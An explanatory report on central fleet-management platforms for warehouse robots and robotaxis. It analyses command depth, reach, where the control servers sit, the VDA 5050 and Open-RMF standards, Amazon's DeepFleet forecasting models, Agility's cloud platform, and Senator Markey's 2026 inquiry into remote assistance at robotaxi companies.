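# Central fleet-management platforms as control points for robots, robotaxis and drones

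## What a fleet-management platform is and what it can command

A fleet-management platform, or fleet platform, is the software, servers and staff through which one organisation monitors, tasks, configures and updates many machines. Warehouses use such platforms to run mobile robots, robotaxi companies use them to run driverless cars, and drone makers and operators use them for drones. Fleet size shows how many machines take commands from one platform, but not whether its staff can steer them, send them to an address, or only stop them.

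Companies centralise fleet management because a server in contact with every robot can plan better than a robot with data only on its own surroundings. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review, notes that decentralised management mostly finds locally good solutions, because each robot lacks data about distant ones.

Engineers were putting robots' computing outside their bodies before the commercial cloud existed. Sheta, Ghatasheh and colleagues trace the practice in *Robotics Evolution* (2019) to the "remote-brained robots" of the researcher M. Inaba. One of these, an ape-like machine, weighed about 2.5 kilograms with its batteries, because a workstation elsewhere did the heavy computing and sent motion signals by radio. The engineering society IEEE set up a committee on networked robotics in 2001, according to *ElasticROS* (2022), and in 2010 James Kuffner, then at Google,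 coined the term "cloud robotics" for machines that rely on remote data or code. Kuffner wanted lighter, cheaper robots with more computing behind them, and the ability to command many robots from one place was more or less a by-product.

### One task, from order to motor

At a Volvo truck plant, six robots carry mufflers about 150 metres from a pre-assembly area to the assembly line, among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to trace one delivery through each level of control.

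A transport job begins when the plant's logistics system, part of its business software, issues a request. Brorsson and colleagues write this request as τ = [A, B, T_A, T_B], where A and B are the start and destination, and T_A and T_B are the windows of permitted arrival times at each. The request specifies what has to move and by when, but not which robot goes or what route it takes.

The fleet server, here a small cluster of computers on the site, makes those choices. A fleet manager picks a robot and a nominal path over a predefined road network, using the robots' current positions and a map of occupied floor areas. A path planner then turns the nominal path into a motion plan. In the general architecture behind the system, scheduling covers the hours ahead, choices such as overtaking or stopping cover a few minutes at most, and the planned trajectory covers only a few seconds.

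The factory Wi-Fi carries the plan to the robot as waypoints and simple motion commands. Nothing is decided at this step, but a late or missing message can spoil the results of all the earlier steps. A low-level controller on the robot compares the plan with the motors' measured rotation and adjusts the motors. A short-range radar and a bumper can trigger emergency braking on board, and a button on the handle lets a worker take manual control.

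Volvo's robots are unusually dependent on the central system. They have no cameras or laser scanners of their own and get their positions from fifteen ceiling cameras. *Managing a Fleet of Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMR) using Cloud Robotics Platform* (Singhal, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that leaves much more to the robots. In a laboratory trial with three robots, a person or a company's business software set the destinations, and a central planner sent each robot a list of grid cells to cross. Each robot located itself and avoided obstacles with its own sensors. The planner also kept a cancel flag for each robot, which, when set, made the robot discard its goals and take up the new list.

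*A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2026) describes a design between these two. A central Traffic Manager computes the paths of heavy factory vehicles and, as they drive, grants permission for one stretch of the route after another, never giving conflicting stretches to two vehicles at once. The Traffic Manager can therefore hold a vehicle by withholding its next permission.

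For road vehicles, the dividing line has a legal definition. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The definition expressly excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. A robotaxi company's server can therefore pick the passenger and the address while the car's onboard system does all the driving.

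### Five levels of command depth

A control point is an account, server, key or team whose commands many machines accept. Its command depth is how much it can make a machine do. Five levels cover most of what fleet platforms offer.

1. Stop or disable. The control point halts a machine or keeps it from starting. For a driverless car the proper form of this is a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on.
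2. Dispatch. The control point assigns tasks, destinations or routes, and the machine carries them out with its own software. The robot in *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a published dataset, has an interface of this kind: outside software can read the robot's state and submit navigation commands.
3. Change limits. The control point redraws a geofence (a boundary in software that limits where a machine may go), lowers a speed cap, or rules out certain weather.
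4. Move directly. A distant person or program sets steering, braking or acceleration in real time.
5. Replace software. An over-the-air update changes the program that interprets all the other commands.

California has recent examples of the third level on public roads. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The officials have the legal authority to close the area, but the manufacturer's platform sends the commands to the cars. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state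 freeways*.

Remote assistance spans more than one level. Under California's definition, a remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may also supply revised goals, which amounts to dispatch, or alert the driving system that it needs to fall back to a stop. A remote driver, which is a separate role, steers and brakes the vehicle in real time.

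The list is only roughly in order of danger. Five hundred cars stopping at once in the wrong places could block a city's ambulances, which a single remotely driven car could not do. Software replacement does belong last, because new software can ignore geofences and stop commands, but it cannot give a machine parts that it lacks. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) represents everything the company's warehouse robots do with four kinds of action: drive forward, rotate, load or unload, and wait. With its software rewritten, such a robot would still be a low wheeled platform with a lift or a conveyor belt. A brake or cut-off that works through its own wiring would also still work, but one that exists only in the software might not.

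### Reach, and an invented fleet of 3,000

Reach is the number of machines that one control point can command. It is misleading when stated without depth, especially when the total is large. Amazon has deployed hundreds of thousands of robots, but *DeepFleet* describes coordination as a problem on each floor, where hundreds of robots get in one another's way. The worldwide total is therefore a poor guide to how many robots a given dispatcher can send somewhere. It might be a better guide to how many could receive the same software, but that is a separate question with its own evidence.

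Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company runs 3,000 driverless cars in six cities, 500 in each.

| Who acts | Reach | Command depth |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant answering one request | 1 | Advice or a revised goal, which the car's own system carries out |
| Remote driver | 1 | Move directly |
| City dispatcher | 500 | Dispatch |
| Safety desk with a fleet-wide halt | 3,000 | Stop |
| Anyone able to release software | 3,000 | Replace software |

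It is true but not very informative to say that the company controls 3,000 cars, because the people involved differ in how many cars they can reach and how much they can do to each one. A remote driver has extensive control over very few cars. Thirty remote drivers working at the same moment would move 30 cars, one per cent of the fleet, so labour limits direct driving by people. The safety desk can reach every car but can do only one thing to it. Only the people in the last row of the table have full control over every car, and there may be very few of them.

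The way a fleet is organised can change these numbers without any change to the cars. If each city held its own signing key, and its cars accepted only software signed with that key, the largest reach at the deepest level would drop from 3,000 to 500. A staged release, such as sending an update to 30 cars first and waiting a day, does less. It gives staff time to catch a fault, but whoever controls the later stages can still reach all 3,000 cars.

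The number of robots an operator can command can also depend on a line in a settings file. *Robofleet*, an open-source system (Sikand, Zartman and colleagues, 2021), uses one server to relay messages between robots and operators. An authorisation table lists which message channels each sender may use, either by name or by pattern. A pattern that matches one robot's navigation channel lets an operator command that robot, but a looser pattern could let the same operator command the whole fleet. A platform can also command robots from different makers. The warehouse design in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) uses Open-RMF, software that allocates tasks to robots from several vendors through an adapter for each. Shared message standards serve the same purpose.

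### Where the controlling servers sit

In a vendor cloud, the maker of the machines runs the servers. The customer's machines depend on an internet connection, the maker's servers, a valid account, and the maker staying in business and being willing to serve them. In an operator cloud, the company that uses the machines runs the platform on remote servers that it owns or rents. It still needs the connection and the hosting, and it usually depends on the maker for new software, but the maker cannot stop daily operations just by closing an account. A robotaxi company that develops its own driving system and runs its own service is both maker and operator, so the two arrangements are the same for its cars.

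On-premises control puts the fleet software on servers at the site where the machines work, so daily operation needs local power and a local network. Updates, licence checks and the maker's technical support may still come from outside, and somebody could cut or misuse any of these connections. The word "cloud" does not show where the servers are, since Brorsson and colleagues use "on-premise cloud" for computers inside the factory.

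An air-gapped control system has no network connection to the outside. Staff carry updates in by hand, and orders must be given on site or carried in too. The system can run as long as it has power, spare parts and people who understand it.

Both local arrangements still have a control point. Volvo's six robots get their positions and plans from a cluster in their own factory, and if it fails, all six lose both. Local control means the control point can reach at most the machines on one site, instead of every customer's machines.

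### Losing a platform and having it captured

An operator loses a platform when the servers or the connection stop working. Capture means that someone unauthorised sends commands that the machines accept as genuine. Loss and capture require different defences, but people easily confuse them because both can leave a street full of stationary vehicles.

When machines lose their central server, what happens next depends on what they can do alone. In the simplest of the three arrangements that Singhal and colleagues compared, every robot relied on one master process. If that process fails, programs can no longer request services from one another. Message channels that are already open keep working, but no program can open a new one. When each robot had its own master process, one failure did not bring down the rest. Losing the server doesn't give anyone the power to send a machine somewhere,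 and the machine may finish its task, wait, or stop, according to rules its makers wrote beforehand.

An attacker who takes over a fleet-management platform gains whatever control it already had over the robots. In Robofleet, for example, the server is the only way into the system, and Sikand and colleagues placed authentication only there. This spares the robots the computing work and lets administrators set permissions in one place. Authorised users can send navigation commands from a web browser. The design also means that an intruder who took over the server could send the same commands to every connected robot, and someone who stole an operator's account would have that account's permissions.

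Some defences against loss make capture easier. A spare server keeps the fleet running when the first one fails, but it also gives attackers a second machine to break into. A car that can run without its server copes better with an outage, but is harder to halt from the centre if something goes wrong with the car itself. Even a long list of outages is therefore weak evidence of how hard a platform is to capture.

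### What each kind of evidence can show

Technical documents and experiments show which commands an interface accepts and how a design divides decisions between server and machine, but not whether a commercial fleet uses that design. Company disclosures give more information about how fleets operate, especially about staffing and who is allowed to do what, but companies choose what to disclose and outsiders can seldom check it.

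A recorded fleet-wide command is stronger evidence of what a platform can do. If a maker has once changed the limits on every machine of a certain model, the platform could reach at least that many machines, and had at least that much control over them, on that day. The number of machines under one company is an upper bound on reach, often a loose one, because some machines will be switched off, out of contact or running old software.

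Outages provide evidence about loss and reveal shared dependence, sometimes on a supplier nobody had thought about. Evidence about capture comes from security tests and actual break-ins, which prove that someone could gain a certain level of control over a particular version of a product. A flaw found on one robot does not show that the same attack works on ten thousand. Trials of local and air-gapped control show which functions keep working without outside connections and for how long, usually at one site with a few machines.

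## Technical documents and planning experiments on warehouse robots

VDA 5050 is a common set of messages meant to let a factory run mobile robots from different makers with one controller instead of several. Two German industry associations publish it, VDA for carmakers and VDMA for machine builders. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Its use is voluntary, but a robot that follows it can, in principle, work under any controller that also follows it. The document is therefore close to a list of what a central system can make such a robot do.

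### Orders, immediate actions and lost contact in VDA 5050

The controller, which the standard calls fleet control, exchanges messages with the robots through a message broker, a server to which they all connect. Each message carries the name of a channel, and the broker forwards it to every client subscribed to that channel. VDA suggests names such as vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order, where KIT is the manufacturer and 0001 is the robot's serial number. Each robot subscribes to its own order channel, and fleet control publishes there.

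An order describes a route as a chain of points and the stretches between them, each marked as released or unreleased by fleet control. The robot may drive only on the released part, the "base". The rest, the "horizon", is the current plan for what comes afterwards. In VDA's worked example, the first order runs through points f, d, g, b and h, but releases only f, d and g. The robot must stop at g unless fleet control releases more of the route before it gets there. An update then releases b and h and adds an unreleased point, i. It also repeats g so the robot can check that the new stretch joins the end of the old one.

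Fleet control can change the horizon (the unreleased part of a robot's route) at any time, but not the base (the released part). Wireless messages can arrive late or get lost, so fleet control must treat every released stretch as already driven. A robot that loses contact with the broker keeps its order, continues to the last released point, and waits there.

The length of the base determines how far a robot can travel beyond the reach of a central stop command. If a controller releases 30 metres at a time and the robots drive at 1.5 metres per second, a robot that loses contact just after a release would keep moving for 20 seconds. With releases of 3 metres, it would stop within two seconds, but it would also brake whenever a message came slightly late. VDA 5050 does not specify a length, so each site has to choose its own compromise.

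In the other direction, each robot sends a state report at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant changes, such as its load, operating mode or list of errors. Waiting for a missed report would be a slow way to detect a lost connection, so each robot leaves a message with the broker when it connects, and the broker publishes that message if the robot disconnects unexpectedly.

Fleet control uses "instant actions" for commands that cannot wait until the robot reaches a set point in its route. Every robot must support three of them: pause, resume and cancel. A pause keeps the order in memory, while a cancellation clears it. After a cancellation, a robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may first continue to the next point. Since a robot accepts a new order only when it is idle, fleet control must cancel a busy robot's order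 before sending it a new one. VDA warns that even the cancellation may not arrive. Orders and instant actions are both sent on a best-effort basis, without a delivery receipt, and the next state report shows whether the robot complied.

Many robots have a pause button on the machine itself. At sites configured to allow it, fleet control can use the resume command to restart a robot that a worker has paused by hand. The standard expressly leaves safety requirements to others, so its commands do not govern an emergency stop with its own wiring.

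Version 3.0 also extends central control to robots that choose their own routes. In its release announcement, VDA (2026) explained that the robots now plan in detail between given points, while the central system still influences where and how they move. Fleet control does this by drawing zones, which can be closed to robots, have a speed limit or require permission to enter. A robot requests permission and stays out until it receives a grant, so it also stays out if the connection breaks. A grant can expire, or fleet control can withdraw it. A robot already inside then stops, continues or leaves, depending on a setting in the zone, and stops if the setting is missing.

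| Command depth | What fleet control can send under VDA 5050 |
|---|---|
| Stop or disable | Pause, cancel, hibernate, shut down |
| Dispatch | Routes, with instructions to pick up or drop loads |
| Change limits | Forbidden areas, speed caps, permission zones, new maps |
| Move directly | An exact path that the robot must follow, but no live steering |
| Replace software | No predefined command |

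Two entries in this table need a qualification. Fleet control can also overwrite a robot's estimate of its own position, a routine step when a robot changes floors in a lift. A false position could indirectly send a robot somewhere it should not go, at least until its sensor readings contradicted that position. The empty entry for software offers limited reassurance, because manufacturers may add actions of their own. IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work, confirms in *What is the VDA 5050?* that manufacturers can keep using proprietary functions alongside the standard.

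Local staff can take a robot out of fleet control by switching it to manual mode. The robot then immediately deletes its order, and fleet control is not allowed to send it orders or instant actions. In "intervened" mode, a person drives the robot, but it keeps its order and resumes it afterwards. Both modes require someone to stand next to the robot, so they are much less practical for two hundred stuck robots than for one.

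None of the suggested channel names is for addressing every robot at once. To halt 500 robots, fleet control would publish 500 pause messages, which a short program can do almost instantly. Whether a site has a single button for this depends on the fleet-control software it bought.

### Open-RMF, a layer above several controllers

VDA 5050 assumes one controller per fleet. But a hospital might have delivery robots from one company and cleaning robots from another, each with a fleet manager that its vendor insists on keeping. Open-RMF, the open-source software that allocates tasks across vendors, also coordinates traffic between such fleets.

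OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes RMF's central component as a traffic schedule, a database of the planned paths of all the robots in a building. Each fleet manager reports its robots' routes and can plan around the other fleets' routes. If the schedule shows two robots heading for the same place at the same time, it notifies the managers concerned. Each manager submits its preferred routes, then responds to the others' proposals with routes that could accommodate them. A separate program, the judge, selects one set of proposals, and the managers carry it out.

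The company that installs the system supplies the judge and can write it so that urgent jobs always win. A fleet manager with an emergency delivery may even deliberately post a conflicting route to force a negotiation that it will win. Although the judge never steers a robot, whoever configures it determines whose robots wait. That power is useful in a hospital corridor, and it would be easy to overlook in a list of who commands which robots.

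How much Open-RMF can do to a particular robot depends on what the vendor exposes. OSRF distinguishes four arrangements:

- With full control, Open-RMF chooses the path of each robot.
- With traffic-light control, it can only pause and resume them.
- With read-only access, it knows where they are, and the other fleets have to keep out of their way.
- With no interface, the fleet cannot take part, and is likely to end up in deadlock with the others.

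A shared space can hold at most one read-only fleet, because two fleets that nobody can ask to yield may block each other indefinitely.

Even full control counts as dispatch by the terms used here. In the support thread *Unable to Control ROS1 Simulation with Free Fleet without Running RMF Simulation*, a developer told a user whose robot was straying from its lanes between waypoints that the full-control adapter manages only high-level navigation commands, in the form of a path of many waypoints. According to a reply in *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*, the weaker traffic-light version was meant for the narrow case of robots that already worked with a building's systems and accepted only pause and resume commands from Open-RMF. The robot's vendor still handled doors and lifts.

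These layers can also be stacked. *Announcing RMF Fleet Adapter for InOrbit* describes a connection that lets Open-RMF control robots through InOrbit, a commercial cloud platform. Such a robot has two control points above it. A failure in either could stop it from receiving new work, and an intruder in InOrbit's cloud would not need access to Open-RMF to interfere with the robot.

### Why planners centralise and then divide the work

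Suppose ten robots share a floor of 1,000 cells. Each robot can be in any cell, so together they have up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint positions. Ruling out two robots in the same cell removes only about 4 per cent of these. If every robot can wait or move in one of four directions, there are 5¹⁰ joint moves at each step, nearly ten million. No computer can search all these positions and moves while the robots are driving.

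Planning for each robot separately takes far less computation than planning for all of them together. For ten robots on a grid of 1,000 cells, ten separate searches cover 10,000 positions in total, and each search takes almost no time. But two robots that plan without regard to each other can meet head-on in an aisle one cell wide. A central planner can prevent this, though it rarely computes the best plan for the whole fleet.

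Prioritised planning routes the robots one at a time, and each robot treats those already routed as moving obstacles. The method is fast, but a robot early in the order may take the only corridor that a later one needs. Conflict-based search starts with each robot's ideal route and looks for a collision. When it finds one, it splits the problem into two cases, each forbidding one of the two robots from being in that cell at that moment. It repeats this until no collisions remain. The resulting plan can be optimal, but each collision can double the number of cases, so twenty collisions could produce a million cases. *DeepFleet*, Amazon's paper on predicting robot traffic, notes that both methods struggle to plan in real time on dense floors.

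Large systems simplify the problem further. A windowed planner resolves only the collisions due in the next few seconds, then plans again. A zoned planner splits the floor into areas and handles traffic at the borders separately. VDA 5050 suits the windowed approach well because the base holds the part of a route that the planner has settled, and the horizon holds the part it can still revise. Other systems use learned methods. *DeepFleet* cites work that coordinated up to 10,000 robots in simulation by training software to imitate good plans.

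An early commercial system made the same compromise. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built low robots that carry shelves to workers. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how a central program called the Job Manager assigned which robot would bring which shelf to which worker. Each robot had its own software agent, which planned the route using A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. For example, if the Job Manager assigned robot X to take shelf Y to station Z, the station's agent would send X a request for Y, and X's agent would look up Y's location and plan the trip. The station did not need the shelf's location to make the request, and the robot could carry it out without information about what the worker needed from the shelf.

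Wurman and colleagues gave four reasons for not optimising everything together. Orders arrived all day for shipment the same day, which left no quiet period for a long computation. A single problem could involve tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins. The best allocation depended on how the robots would get in one another's way, which kept changing. And people at the stations worked at unpredictable speeds, so even a perfect plan would soon have been wrong. Kiva's software instead used rules of thumb to estimate how efficient each choice would be. For instance, it favoured sending an order to a station where other orders needed the same products, because a shelf brought there once could then serve several orders.

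The office-supplies company Staples started with 30 Kiva robots at a Pennsylvania warehouse in the summer of 2006 and soon had well over 150, running around the clock. Workers filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyor system. Kiva's engineers also simulated a site with 1,500 robots.

Authority remained central even though the planning was divided among agents. When an electrician had to drive a lifting platform onto the floor of one customer's warehouse, staff blocked off a large area in the software, and the robots went around it. This single central change altered where every robot on the floor could go. Wurman and colleagues listed the freedom to spread the computation over as many servers as necessary among the benefits of the design, so "agent" did not mean a computer on board a robot.

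The designers also advertised a system with no single point of failure, by which they meant that one broken robot would not stop the warehouse as a broken conveyor would. But only the Job Manager assigned work. The designers wanted every agent to cope with the failure of the others, so if the Job Manager had failed, robots might well have finished the trips they had begun, but they would not have received new ones.

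All these difficulties limit how well one system can coordinate the movement of a very large group of robots on the same floor. Stop commands and software updates need no such coordination, so the work of sending them grows only in proportion to the number of robots. A platform that can barely keep 1,000 robots from jamming can still halt all of them. The difficulty of path planning therefore gives no protection against a bad command that every robot can carry out alone.

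### A humanoid fleet that runs from a commercial cloud

Agility Robotics rents out humanoid robots that work in warehouses and factories. Its fleet platform, Arc, runs in Amazon's commercial cloud, according to the abstract of an engineering talk by Corpuz and Bogle (2026). The slides (Bogle and Corpuz 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*) show that Arc handles tasks, workflows and settings, while a second company platform manages the robots' identities, security and software delivery.

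From the cloud side, Arc resembles any online business service, with a web interface and engineers on call. But it has to reach robots over unreliable Wi-Fi, and the connection gets worse as they move. Bogle and Corpuz list three remedies: keeping long-lived sessions over MQTT (the message protocol that VDA 5050 also uses), storing messages at the robot's end of the link, and reconciling the two sides' records later. While the connection is down, the cloud and the robot can each hold information that the other lacks. The engineers want the system to mark such states as unknown rather than show an old position as if it were current.

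If the connection fails after a robot carries out a command but before the confirmation reaches Arc, Arc cannot distinguish this from a command that never arrived, so it has to send the command again after reconnecting. Repeating "move one metre forward" would leave the robot a metre too far along, but repeating "go to shelf 12" would do no harm. Bogle and Corpuz require every command that Arc sends to its robots to be idempotent, meaning that it can be repeated harmlessly.

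VDA 5050 takes almost the same approach. Picking up and dropping a load are its only predefined actions that are not idempotent, and fleet control cannot send them as instant actions. It attaches them to a route instead, where every order and update has a number. A robot ignores a second copy of the same update and rejects an older update that arrives after a newer one. These rules protect against accidental network errors but would not stop an intruder, who could use the next number.

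Agility's second platform has deeper access to the robots than Arc. It sends out software, settings, AI models, calibrations and the robots' passwords and keys over the air. The slides describe these releases as declarative, meaning that staff specify what should be on a machine and software keeps adjusting the machine until it matches. A robot that is offline when staff make a change should therefore receive it on reconnecting. A lost connection only delays a faulty update, but it can make a stop command arrive too late to be useful.

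The same platform manages chargers and safety systems as well as robots. Bogle and Corpuz describe several restrictions on access to it. Machines open their connections outwards, so nobody can connect directly to them from the internet. Staff get access for a particular role when they need it, using short-lived credentials that the company can revoke, and the system records connections. It also has an emergency override, which engineers call "break glass" access. Because separate platforms handle tasks and software, Agility could prevent someone who assigns work in Arc from also rewriting the robot's programs, but whether it does depends on who holds which account.

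One slide equates dependence on the cloud with "blast radius", an engineers' term for how much else fails when one component does. This is a frank admission from a company that sells a cloud service. Bogle and Corpuz emphasize noticing failures sooner and repairing them faster, rather than trying to prevent every failure.

### DeepFleet's four models and their errors

Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that the company cannot simulate a couple of thousand robots faster than real time, although it knows exactly which algorithms they run, because its existing planners already use all the available computing time. A trained model can give a rough forecast of the traffic much more quickly. *DeepFleet* presents four such models, trained on records of robot movement from Amazon's warehouses.

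The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its last few states and actions and from its surroundings, which include the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects. A simple simulator then moves the robots in turn. A robot waits if its predicted move needs a cell that another has already reserved. Repeating this cycle produces a forecast for the whole floor.

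The robot-floor model also predicts the actions of individual robots, but uses information about the entire floor and every other robot. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel, and predicts the next picture, much as a video model would. The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of points and passes information along the connections.

The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors not used in training. Each model forecast the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared its forecasts with what the robots actually did.

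| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

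The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after the researchers shifted the two in time to get the best match. State error covers things such as whether a robot is carrying something, and timing error covers when it loads and unloads. The last column gives the error in the delay share, which the researchers define as (t_total − t_free) / t_total, where t_total is the robots' actual travel time and t_free is the time they would have needed if they could pass through one another. If trips that took 100 seconds would have taken 80 on an empty floor, the delay share is 20 per cent. The error is relative to that share, so the robot-centric model's 3.40 per cent would mean a forecast of roughly 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. The image-floor model's error would mean a forecast of about 57 per cent.

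The best model predicted the amount of congestion very well but was much less accurate about where a given robot would be. Its average position error of 8.68 metres is too large to help prevent collisions between robots, but it may be small enough for planning software to predict whether the north end of the floor is about to become congested.

The table makes the comparison between designs look clearer than it is. The robot-centric model had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model, and the graph-floor model was a small fraction of the size of the other three. The researchers acknowledge that the differences in size make direct comparison difficult. They still conclude that the picture-based design is probably unsuitable, since its robots jumped implausibly from one second to the next, and that giving every robot information about the whole floor wastes capacity.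 They compared the four models only with one another. Without a simple baseline, such as a forecast that congestion in the next minute will equal congestion in the last one, it is hard to judge how good the 3.40 per cent figure is.

Larger versions of the robot-centric and graph-floor models did better on the same amount of data. For the graph-floor design, the researchers estimated that about a billion parameters would be the best model size for a training run of 10²² operations, which would take a small cluster a few weeks.

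### The 10 per cent claim, and whether the model gives orders

When Amazon announced DeepFleet in 2025, alongside its millionth robot, it promised that the model would coordinate the fleet's movements and improve travel time by 10 per cent. None of the test results show whether the robots became faster, and the announcement includes no method, comparison group or list of sites. Amazon Science later wrote of a 10 per cent gain in the "efficiency" of robot deployments, which may or may not be the same quantity.

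In the earlier example of a floor where trips last 100 seconds, including 20 seconds of delay, a 10 per cent cut in travel time would mean eliminating half of all congestion if the robots' routes stayed equally long. The claim would be easier to meet if better task assignment also shortened the routes, which it could do by giving each job to a nearer robot. Amazon has the data to show which of these happened. Until it publishes them, the 10 per cent is a company's statement about its own product, and the error table supports it only indirectly.

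The company's accounts also differ on what the model does. Amazon Science states near the beginning of its article that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but the end of the article describes predicting congestion as the initial use and producing task assignments as a longer-term goal. A trade site reprinted the article as *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (Durham, 2025). Both claims in that headline are wrong, because the models borrow their architecture from language models but process robot positions, not text, and managing the fleet was still an ambition.

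*DeepFleet* makes more cautious claims. It describes warehouses in which a centralised coordinator issues the tasks and the models forecast how the robots will move while carrying them out. It also mentions applications that the researchers are still working to develop. In August 2025, the DeepFleet models most likely informed planning by supplying forecasts to other software, which chose the tasks and routes and sent the commands. Nothing in the published material shows the models commanding a robot.

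The step from prediction to command is small, however, because the robot-centric model's output is a next action for each robot, such as "rotate" or "move forward", and an order could take the same form. Amazon could use the predictions as commands without new robots if it chose to and had enough confidence in the result. The 8.68 metres is one reason to hesitate for now. Another is that the models learned by imitating recorded traffic, which Amazon's current planners had produced. Without further training, models put in charge of the robots would at best reproduce those planners' decisions quickly.

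### Credentials and site boundaries

A VDA 5050 robot rejects an order that is malformed, starts too far away, refers to an unknown map, or requires lifting a load higher than the robot can reach. These checks test whether the robot can carry out the order, not whether the sender was authorized to give it.

VDA leaves that to whoever configures the broker, and excludes cybersecurity from the standard's scope. The consequences are clearest in the action that renews a robot's certificates, the files it uses to prove its identity and recognise the broker. Fleet control sends the robot web addresses for downloading new keys. Because the robot cannot verify who sent an instant action, VDA requires an encrypted download and advises checking the new certificates before the robot activates them. In practice, permission to publish on a robot's channels is nearly permission to command it. The specification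 does not settle whether a factory keeps that permission to itself or shares it with a robot maker or a software contractor.

VDA 5050 also doesn't specify whether warehouses should share a broker. Its suggested channel names have fields for a robot's manufacturer and serial number, but not for its site. A company with ten warehouses could comply with the standard by installing a broker in each, in which case a stolen fleet-control account would reach only the robots in one building. It could also comply by connecting all ten to one broker in the cloud, where only a list of permissions would separate them.

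Agility's slides describe a single-tenant form of Arc, with one customer per installation, and a multi-tenant form, in which several customers share an installation. One slide is titled "Scaling Up – Fleets of Fleets". A shared installation makes it technically plausible that one Agility account could command robots at two customers' sites, but the slides do not establish that such an account exists or that anyone has used one.

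In the Amazon material, records from warehouses worldwide flow into one training set. This proves that information travels from the warehouses to the centre, but commands need not travel back along the same path. To find out whether one person can command machines at many sites, an investigator would need the broker's permission list, the names of those who can release software, or the log of a command that went to all of them.

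## What robotaxi companies disclosed about their operations centres

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven American self-driving companies about the people who help their vehicles from a distance. The replies describe in unusual detail what staff in an operations centre can do to a car. Markey asked only about these remote assistants, not about the engineers who release a company's software, who may have far more power over its cars.

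### Seven companies and 14 questions

Six of the companies, Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro, run or develop driverless passenger vehicles. The seventh, Aurora, runs driverless trucks. Eleven of the questions were about how remote assistance works, including whether assistants ever drive a vehicle, how often they step in, where they sit and how long messages take. The other three covered crashes in which an assistant played a part, staff training, and internal policies such as the number of vehicles per operator. Markey's most serious worry in the letters was that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Opens Investigation*, 2026).

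Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February, the deadline. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) addressed the questions one by one, while Nuro and Zoox wrote general letters that covered some of them. Tesla replied last, on 26 March. Markey's staff also sent follow-up questions, and published their findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

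The senator's inquiry was fairly systematic for a political inquiry. Every company got the same questions, named executives signed the answers, and the senator's office published the letters, so anyone can check the inquiry's conclusions against them. But nobody visited an operations centre or examined any logs, and companies are not required to answer a senator's letter.

None of the companies revealed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility claimed commercial confidentiality for the same three questions, which covered the frequency of assistance, incidents and internal policies. Tesla skipped those three and the question on latency, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies", and Nuro argued that disclosing details could create security weaknesses.

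Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that by 2026 the proportion was about 6 per cent. This suggests that its cars got better at passing such obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

### How a Waymo car gets advice

When the driving system in a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to remote assistance, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without an answer. Software then finds an available agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is still in the car, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

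The agent studies the scene and sends back a fact or a suggested path. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds". The driving system stays in control throughout, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the situation itself before the answer arrives. If it still needs the advice, it compares the suggestion with current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After replying, the agent returns to a general pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

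Agents in this system do not watch cars or choose which one to advise. Tesla described a similar rule, under which internal software assigns operators to vehicles and operators cannot connect at will. Someone who stole an agent's account could therefore reach only one car at a time and could not choose which one. The software that assigns the requests can reach many more cars than any agent can, and neither company identified who can change it.

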